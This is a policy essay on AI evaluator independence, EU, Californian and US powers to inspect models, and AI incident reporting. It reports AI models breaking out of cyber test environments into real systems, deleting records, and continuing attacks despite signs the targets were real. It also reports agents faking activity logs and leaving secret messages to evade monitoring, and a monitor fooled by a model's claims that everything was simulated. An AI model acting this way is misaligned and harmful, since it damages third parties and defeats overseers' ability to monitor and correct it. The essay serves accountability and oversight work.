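A redaction right does less damage because the conclusion is still published. Suppose an evaluator rates a risk as moderate because of three incidents, and the company redacts all three. Readers learn the rating but can't judge the reasoning. If the evaluator may say that the rating depends on redacted evidence, readers at least know what to ask for, instead of just seeing a report that looks poorly supported.

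This right was useful in November, when METR published two reports on the same day. At the top of its study, METR could say that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In its review of Anthropic's automated-research section, METR could say that it had described every redaction important to its conclusions. Readers could therefore see how much they had to take on trust in each case.

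METR has become stricter about whose donations it accepts. It is funded mainly by donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder Beth Barnes once said that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, other than senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. METR no longer accepts donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct.

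### Six METR employees inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members got company equipment, workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk.

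METR had already tried shorter visits. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, later did the same at OpenAI. A long-term team can also watch a model change during training and see what staff do when a safeguard raises an alarm.

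Anthropic still withholds some information, including customer data, legally privileged communications and the architecture of its models. According to 春夏冬, the company says it excludes the architecture because evaluators also work with competitors, which would make a leak damaging, and because the details rarely matter for assessing risk. Anthropic says it can share them when they do matter, with explicit internal approval. It has also walled the six off from other METR staff, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for colleagues at METR to check the team's interpretation of the evidence.

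Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest tier, evaluators get only the access a narrow investigation needs, and Anthropic must approve what they publish. In the middle tier, they see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may require certain redactions. METR is in the top tier, where evaluators have the same publication rights as in the middle tier but much deeper access.

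Evaluators can learn a lot on more limited terms. For a pilot review, SecureBio received the unredacted text of Anthropic's February risk report and 110 pages of additional material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with the company's ratings of chemical and biological risk. But Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, so it could have suppressed a disagreement, and readers have to judge SecureBio's agreement with that in mind.

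Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. That is hard to reconcile with its choice of the consulting firm Accenture as another embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture directly while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Neither kind of funding exists yet. The partnership covers tests of Anthropic's models and safeguards, but also work to build up both companies' abilities. After Enron, Congress barred accountants from providing many such services to clients they audit.

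METR meets the financial condition better than Accenture because it takes no cash. Its operational independence from Anthropic is harder to argue for, since its team works on Anthropic's computers with access that Anthropic grants.

### Gyges's objection

Gyges (2026) attacked the plan in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, which appeared on 16 September, after Amodei's promise but before the terms were published. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too financially entangled to check it, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.

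Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. That depends on who at METR works on which company. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly, which would be a sensible way to find out. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose unresolved conflicts in its assessments, but it applies the policy itself.

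METR lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff, besides its leadership and policy team, which roughly matches Gyges's estimate of 35. Gyges exaggerates in joking that there may be too few people working on evaluations for a poker game, since six METR employees now work inside Anthropic alone. But six people can't follow everything that thousands of Anthropic employees do. METR may be able to grow, because it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it has to compete with AI companies' salaries.

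On funding, Gyges is right that METR accepts free tokens, which other customers pay for. Gyges estimates that they would sell for many millions of dollars. Gyges also traces indirect links between METR and Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, funded the organization from which METR later split off. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. According to Gyges, METR recently received $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that Coefficient Giving had funded. METR's list of supporters names neither RAND nor Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others", so it doesn't rule them out. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR but concedes that there is no proof. These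 links do show how few people and funders the field has.

Gyges treats revocable access as the least of these objections, but it is the hardest to answer. A bank can't dismiss its government examiner, whereas Anthropic describes its own arrangement as voluntary and so can presumably end it. METR has admitted that the need for good relationships influenced its pilot. Anthropic later gave up its veto, which protects what METR publishes while it has access but doesn't guarantee that the access will continue.

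Gyges also accuses METR of complicity for failing to correct Amodei's comparison with bank supervision. METR has been open about its limits. It denied that its early work was auditing and wrote that its 2026 pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Nine days after Gyges's article, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it was premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies don't make standardized claims about risk and researchers have no settled methods for testing them. None of these statements is a reply to Gyges or a rejection of the comparison with banks. Gyges's further charge that Amodei meant to sabotage regulation is a guess about motive.

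METR's later work is a reason not to dismiss the organization altogether. In November, METR said that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed a threshold that the company said they had not. Having friends at a company evidently doesn't stop an evaluator from contradicting it. But METR agreed that the overall risk was low, so this case doesn't show what happens when an embedded evaluator concludes that a company should stop.

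### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (which appears as SpaceX in the later commitments). Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, and have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board is supposed to receive all the resulting reports and make sure the company fixes the problems found.

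The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord refers only vaguely to future laws, and Amodei told reporters it was just "a start".

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that each company would hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a timeline for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. The companies promised minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, but set no deadline for the auditor to finish. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are standards to check against.

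Like the system set up after Enron, the accord has an outside auditor and an independent board committee. But it has no equivalent of the PCAOB to inspect the auditors, and no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. A company could also keep its promise by hiring a friendly firm to answer a narrow question.

### Changing who chooses and who pays

Cooling-off periods are the easiest of the proposed remedies to adopt, because an evaluator can write them into its own contracts. Staff could agree not to join a company for a year after evaluating it, and to step aside from an evaluation as soon as the company offers them a job. The second rule is a small burden and closes one of the gaps that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. A ban on evaluators who recently worked at an AI company would be a larger burden, because few people know how to test these models and many of them learned how at the companies.

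Accreditation could come next, but it wouldn't guarantee reliable evaluations, as Gujarat's certified auditors showed. An accrediting body could check an evaluator's finances, security and conflicts of interest today, but it could hardly certify methods that experts haven't agreed on. At a conference in October, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face said that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results difficult to compare, EconoTimes reported.

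Pooled payment has better evidence behind it, and Anthropic says it wants such a system. Companies could pay a levy based on their revenue or computing power, much as listed companies fund the PCAOB. The pool would have to be large. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation and related work over five years, or at least $200 million a year each, which donors are unlikely to match. The pool would also need managers whom the companies can't appoint or remove. Otherwise, a company could complain about a harsh evaluator to the people who set that evaluator's budget. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

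Random assignment would stop a company from picking a lenient evaluator, but it would work poorly today because there are so few qualified evaluators. If only two teams can assess biological risk, choosing between them at random changes little, and if they share donors and former colleagues, they may also miss the same problems. Each new embedded team would also need months to learn the company's systems and would be another possible source of leaks.

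Back-checks could provide part of the benefit at a lower cost. The first team would stay, and a second team, drawn at random, would recheck some of its work. Suppose the first team was too generous on 5 of the 50 claims it examined. If the second team rechecks 10 claims at random, it has about a 69 percent chance of picking at least one of the five. It may not recognize the problem, but the first team would know that its leniency might be caught. The second team would need the same confidential access as the first, and a company can refuse this as long as access is voluntary.

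## Regulators' powers to demand documents and model access

A regulator with the right legal powers can compel a company to hand over documents or open up a model at a time the regulator chooses. It can also put the same questions to competitors, compare their answers, and order a company to fix any problems the regulator finds. METR had none of these powers when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1, and was limited to the ten business days Anthropic gave it.

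The European Union has the strongest legal powers, but by early December 2026 it had publicly used only the mildest of its new ones. Under its AI law, California receives documents but can't inspect models. The US federal government relies on voluntary access, yet in June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

### From a letter to a recall in EU law

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission supervises providers of general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. Every provider must document its models and summarize its training data. The Act applies stricter rules to models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Commission has three main powers to enforce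 these duties.

| Power | When the Commission may use it | What it may demand | The company's protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | To assess whether the company complies; it needs no suspicion | Documents the Act requires, and any further information it needs | The request must state its legal basis, purpose, exact contents and deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk | Access to the model, including source code | The request must give reasons and a deadline, and the company may object to an expert who is not independent |
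| Measures (Article 93) | When "necessary and appropriate" | Compliance, stronger safeguards, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | The company may offer commitments in a dialogue with the AI Office |

A request under Article 91 obliges a company to answer questions it could ignore from an invited reviewer. The request must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can ask the Commission to send a request.

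Regulators can use a company's documents to detect a lie or a selective report, but the documents can also contain the company's honest mistakes, as Anthropic's logs did while its filters were off for contractors.

To find such mistakes, the AI Office may need to test the model itself. Article 92 requires it to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it begins an evaluation. An alert from the scientific panel about a systemic risk can prompt an evaluation. The AI Office may also first hold a "structured dialogue" to ask the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

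The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for access to a model's weights and hosting infrastructure, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The Commission may also ask for every level of access the company gives its own employees. The company must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

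The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This is an important difference from testing by invitation, because a company that can read an evaluator's prompts could train its next model on the test questions or prepare a defense before the evaluator has finished.

The Commission chooses any outside experts and can do so from the scientific panel or through an open call. According to a regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, panel members should be independent of all AI providers and should be paid for work the AI Office requests. The company therefore neither picks nor pays them, unlike the polluting plants in Gujarat. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, but it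 does not have to reject everyone who had one.

Under Article 93, the Commission can demand safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it, so worrying documents alone are not enough. The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model does not depend on such a finding, though a court would presumably expect strong evidence before upholding a recall. If a company offers commitments that would reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

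In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage and a likely violation.

Companies have further rights when the Commission considers a fine. They receive its preliminary findings and have at least 21 days to respond. The draft rules had allowed 14, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. Companies also see the documents behind the findings with confidential parts removed, and outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the full versions under a duty of secrecy. A clause reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* also gives AI providers the procedural rights in an older EU product safety regulation. These include reasons for a decision and normally a chance to respond before it takes effect.

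### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office had no enforcement powers until 2 August 2026, a year after model providers' duties began. During that year it discussed with companies how they assess and reduce risks, in what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". It still treats these talks as its "first tool of choice" and uses its formal powers when the talks are not enough.

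In talks, engineers may explain a weakness more openly than lawyers would in a formal reply, and a small office can hold many meetings. But a company can also use talks to delay a decision. Anthropic agreed in June to share its Mythos model with the EU, but only after months of requests that the Commission could not yet enforce, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

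The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. Mätzler's firm represents model providers and had found the AI Office very cooperative until then.

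Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described some of these questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how they monitor use after release, how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outside recommendations. The answers could also help it judge the voluntary checks. An evaluator may be unable to reveal how a company restricted it, but the company must tell the Commission if asked.

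The Commission did not send the safety questions to every provider of an advanced model, because it was already in close contact with some of them. That may be efficient, but it makes companies harder to compare if one explains its security in a meeting and another answers a questionnaire. The Commission also contacted more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine.

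By September the AI Office also had to deal with the summer's break-ins by models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that Regnier named recall among the Commission's options, which the Commission had not done before over specific incidents.

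Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

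Members of the US Congress had asked Anthropic similar questions by letter and, in their view, did not get full answers. The Commission can penalize an incomplete answer. It is not yet public whether the Commission got better answers.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal cases against both companies could open in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced an Article 92 evaluation of either company's models or published any finding against them.

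### Which models and activities the EU can reach

Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These include Claude Opus 4, the subject of METR's 2025 review, which came out in May 2025. The delay matters little for the most dangerous capabilities, since the strongest models of December 2026 all came out after that cutoff, but it matters more for products that still run on old models.

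The Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market could be a larger gap, because the break-ins happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment, and some lawyers think it doesn't. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

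Article 55 of the Act gives the Commission's reading some support, because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. It also seems odd to require a company to assess these risks but prevent the regulator from asking what happened when the assessment failed. But if the lawyers are right, the EU's powers are weakest during the months of internal testing and use, when outsiders know the least.

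The AI Office also has few staff. In May, before the powers took effect, Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, described the unit responsible for models with systemic risk as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its tests.

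METR's study of Anthropic's research pace took about 27.5 person-weeks to examine one question at one company. If other studies took about as long, four at each of ten companies would take 1,100 person-weeks, or about 25 people working for a year. The EU could easily afford 25 salaries, but it would be much harder to find 25 people who can do the work and have no recent ties to the companies.

### California receives summaries

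California's SB 53 covers the internal use that may fall outside the EU's reach, but the state learns about it only from the company. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and reports to the office.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis of the bill, *SB 53*, lists no power for the state to inspect a model or demand the full assessment behind a summary. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped that requirement to address opponents' concerns. They also removed assessments of internal use from the documents that companies must publish.

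The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and only staff with a specific need may read them. They may be most useful after a model causes harm inside a company. The state can then compare what the company reported in the previous quarter with what its staff knew at the time, and the attorney general can seek the underlying records in a lawsuit. Until then, the state has few ways to notice that a summary leaves something out.

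### Voluntary access and a forced withdrawal in Washington

The federal government has more contact with the models but fewer clear rules. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

The Commerce Department soon showed that it could stop a release anyway. On 12 June it used export controls, which restrict what technology may go abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis on the legal site Lawfare, concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

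A company that knows the government can pull its product has a strong reason to volunteer for a test. This pressure makes access more likely, but it doesn't settle what the government may see, what counts as a failed test or how a company can appeal. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was refusing in early November to release information about its AI testing framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government tests every company's models in the same way.

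In September, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made government review mandatory. The White House Accord, signed later that month, relies instead on evaluators hired by the companies.

Congressional committees can also issue subpoenas, which oblige a company to produce documents or testimony. Without a subpoena, the members who wrote to Anthropic about its break-ins had to accept the answers they received. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, and the law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). A committee could ask for the unredacted version of METR's study, as Mowshowitz has urged. But committees choose their subjects for political reasons as well as technical ones, and they don't routinely test models.

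### Objections to compulsory access

A regulator that can demand a model's weights could also leak them. This risk is serious because anyone who obtained the weights could run the model without its safeguards. The Commission can reduce the risk by testing the model on the company's own infrastructure instead of taking a copy. Before appointing an expert, it must also consider the expert's security arrangements. The power to switch off logging creates another risk, because the company then can't see whether an evaluator is copying something. The Commission could keep its own log and let a security specialist from outside the company inspect it. This would keep the test questions from the company while still monitoring the evaluators.

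Government testers can also cause incidents. In a few of UK AISI's cyber tests, agents with internet access acted against real people. Regulators need the same containment they demand from companies, and its cost is another reason for governments to share facilities.

Critics also doubt that officials understand the models well enough to judge them. UK AISI has run demanding tests, including the 32-step network attack, so a lack of expertise isn't inherent in government. The AI Office can hire outside experts while it builds up its own staff, but many of the best candidates work with AI companies. For example, METR's embedded team knows more about Anthropic's safeguards than almost any other outsider, so the Commission would have to question its independence before appointing it to evaluate Anthropic.

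Legal powers mostly produce paperwork when regulators lack expertise. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarized by Uuk, the signatories point out that the most demanding duties in the AI Act depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including claims about computing power and test results. Checking them would be a better use of scarce experts than reading every document from every company.

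Political pressure can make a government use its access powers too harshly or too leniently. A government could use an inspection to punish a company it dislikes, or to extract information for its own intelligence services. It could also spare a company because another government has threatened to retaliate. The Next Web reported that President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. Under such a threat, the European Commission may hesitate to restrict an American model even if it has strong evidence.

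Abuse is harder when regulators must give written reasons for their requests and ask each company the same questions, and when companies can challenge requests in court. The EU's procedure includes written reasons and court review, but the AI Office decides whether to send companies the same questions. The American framework may contain similar protections, but outsiders cannot confirm this while its terms are secret. A pattern of requests would also be easier to judge if regulators published how many they had sent and to which companies.

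Companies worry that inspections will delay releases. A 30-day review is a real disadvantage when competitors release new models every few months, and people may have to wait for a useful or safer product. The EU's powers don't necessarily cause this delay, because Article 92 does not require a company to wait for an evaluation, although The Next Web wrote that the Commission can demand to evaluate models before release.

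For the public, slow regulators may be the bigger problem. OpenAI disclosed its break-in in July. The Commission sent questions about the incidents in October and was still assessing the replies in December. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. Christoph found a similar pace under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph still thinks these cases made platforms take the law more seriously.

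That effect is plausible for AI companies, since a company that expects questions will keep better records. But a finding about a model the company has already replaced does little to protect users, so regulators should focus their requests on practices that carry over from one model to the next, such as how the company isolates its tests.

The remaining objection is that secret inspections only require the public to trust the regulator instead of the company. The public can't tell whether California's officials read a worrying summary or never opened it. Regulators have to protect trade secrets and dangerous details, but they could publish which claim they checked, what access they had and whether the evidence supported the claim. SB 53 already requires something similar of companies. A developer that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction as far as its reasons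 for secrecy permit, and keep the full text for five years.

### An invented request, from first letter to finding

The invented company that released Model K claimed that the model broke into 2 of 40 simulated business networks, or 5 percent, well below the company's threshold of 20 percent. Suppose the company sells Model K in the EU, and the AI Office classifies it as a model with systemic risk.

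The AI Office sends a request under Article 91 to this company and four competitors. It asks each company to list every cyber test it ran in the past year, published or not, with the number of successes and the amount of text the model could process. The companies have four weeks to reply.

The replies show that the four competitors allowed their models at least ten million tokens per network, while the company allowed Model K only one million. They also reveal an unpublished test in which Model K, with ten million tokens, broke into 4 of 12 networks before the company stopped the test, citing its cost.

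That is a rate of 33 percent, but 12 networks are too few to be conclusive, because a model with a true rate of 20 percent would succeed on 4 or more of them about one time in five. The documents are therefore insufficient, and the AI Office can move to an evaluation under Article 92.

In week 8, after consulting the AI Board, the Commission orders the company to provide access within two weeks. It specifies a version of Model K without trained-in refusals, ten million tokens per network and no logging of the evaluators' work. The company objects to one of the appointed experts, who had advised a competitor eight months earlier, and the Commission replaces that expert.

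The experts build 100 networks that the company has never seen. By week 16, Model K has broken into 30 of them. A model with a true success rate of 20 percent would break into at least 30 only about 1 percent of the time, so the experts conclude that Model K exceeds the company's own threshold when it has enough tokens.

The company replies that few real attackers would use ten million tokens on one network. The experts calculate that an attempt costs less than €200, which many criminals could afford. The AI Office considers this a serious and substantiated concern, so the Commission could now demand safeguards. The company offers in a structured dialogue to add them within 30 days, to use the higher limit when it tests future models, and to report its unpublished tests to the AI Office. The Commission makes these commitments binding in week 24.

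The Commission publishes the model version, the token limit, the result of 30 out of 100 and the commitments. It keeps the networks and attack transcripts secret so that the AI Office can reuse the test and criminals can't learn from it. Readers can now see that the company's reassurance was wrong, although its published count was accurate.

The AI Office still doesn't know why the company stopped the longer test after 12 networks. The company may have wanted to save money or avoid a bad result. To find out, the AI Office would need the internal messages from that week, or an employee who was there and is willing to talk.

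## Incident reports and staff who speak up

An incident can reveal a problem that neither the company nor a regulator had thought of, because it happens under conditions the company didn't choose. Anthropic later conceded that its pre-release tests of how Claude Mythos 5 tends to behave gave no warning of misconduct as serious as the model's break-in during a cybersecurity exercise. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting signs of whether the model was in a simulation or on the real internet.

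One incident disproves a claim that something can't happen, but it is poor evidence of how often it will. Six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic first searched ended in a break-in, about one in 23,500. Anthropic later simulated the situation with an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behavior, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. Neither figure is the rate for ordinary use, because the first probably includes many runs in which the model never came close to accessing a real system, and the second comes from a simulation designed to provoke harm.

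### From detection to a corrected claim

For an incident to lead to a corrected risk assessment, somebody has to notice it, work out what kind of event it was and tell the people affected. Then somebody has to investigate the cause, publish the findings and change the original claim. In 2026 most of these steps went wrong at least once.

The companies were slow to detect the break-ins. Anthropic's earliest known break-in happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August. It found the other three, which dated back as far as April, on 24 July. Anthropic said the two affected organizations it could reach had not noticed anything. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that Hugging Face, the victim in OpenAI's case, stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

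Better monitoring would help, but monitors can fail for the same reason as people. Anthropic checked whether the monitor it uses to look for sabotage and recklessness would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model kept writing that everything was simulated and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic hid the model's reasoning from the monitor, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

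Anthropic also misclassified the incidents at first. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models they had no internet access and the models' reasoning described the targets as part of the exercise. It then reran Mythos 5 from several points in the transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September Anthropic reclassified the behavior as misalignment, specifically biased reasoning and recklessness. The classification affects the remedy, because cutting off internet access fixes an operational failure but doesn't make a model less reckless.

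Anthropic partly blames its wish to disclose quickly for its first interpretation of the break-ins. That is a good reason to have two reports, an early one with the bare facts and a later one that can correct it. The affected organizations need the early one. Anthropic contacted them three days after finding the break-ins and told the public three days later.

Companies don't always disclose incidents fully or promptly. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, mentions a Reuters report that tied OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which AI agents hijacked a German website. Anthropic's July account of its most damaging break-in describes access to several hundred rows of a company's data. Its September summary adds that the model deleted records.

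The last step is easy to forget, but a buyer who looks up a model will probably read its system card and find the old judgment there unless the company has corrected it.

### What companies must report

California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. The text of SB 53 lists four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
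- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage)
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behavior

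Only the last kind can occur before anyone has suffered harm. The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must report to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the state needs only a date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause or name the risk claim that turned out to be wrong.

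New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that align it with California's law and give the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The main difference from California's law is that companies must report incidents faster, within 72 hours. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that New York requires a report once a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, whereas California requires one only when an incident has definitely occurred. Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

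The EU AI Act uses the broader term "serious incident". Providers of models with systemic risk must track and document such incidents and report them "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for reporting. It also asks for a root-cause analysis, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Meta declined to sign the Code, so only the Act's vaguer wording binds it.

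| | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | The four kinds of critical safety incident | Critical safety incidents, in wording largely aligned with California's | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
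| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours | Under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | An annual summary without names | Annual reports by the new office | Nothing that the law guarantees |

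California's first annual summary of incident reports is due to the legislature and the governor on 1 January 2027. It will contain only anonymized, combined information, and the reports themselves are exempt from public-records requests. Because there are so few frontier developers, the state may find it hard to describe even one incident usefully without revealing whose it was. Members of the public can also submit reports through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, but the office is required to review only those from developers.

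### Four break-ins and California's definition

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it could not abort its task. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database. An internal research model broke into accounts unrelated to its exercise and stopped after identifying them as real. When Anthropic reran the last case, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by chance the first time.

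SB 53 may not cover these models. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, the only developers publicly known to have trained one were OpenAI and xAI, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The law encourages reports about smaller models but doesn't require them. Suppose, though, that all four models were large enough.

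Nobody stole or altered a model's weights, and Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries, which rules out the first and third kinds of incident. The law lists a cyberattack without human oversight as one route to catastrophe, but the damage from a few compromised companies is far below a billion dollars. The remaining kind is deception of the developer. Mythos 5's malicious software deceived outsiders, but Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence from the company itself. So none of the four incidents would have been reportable, and California would have learned of them from Anthropic's website, as the public did.

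OpenAI's incident is a closer call. According to Mission Local, AI agents in OpenAI's systems left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs before and during the attack on Hugging Face. That looks like deception to get around monitoring. KQED wrote that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, but the exception covers only deception, and only in tests designed to bring it out. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability.

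The remaining question is whether the deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the law provides no way to measure that. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He may have been right, but outside investigators published their findings about the agents' behavior 16 days later, so he judged the case without the best public evidence on the one category that could apply. SB 53 lets a developer amend a report when it learns more, but only if it has already filed one.

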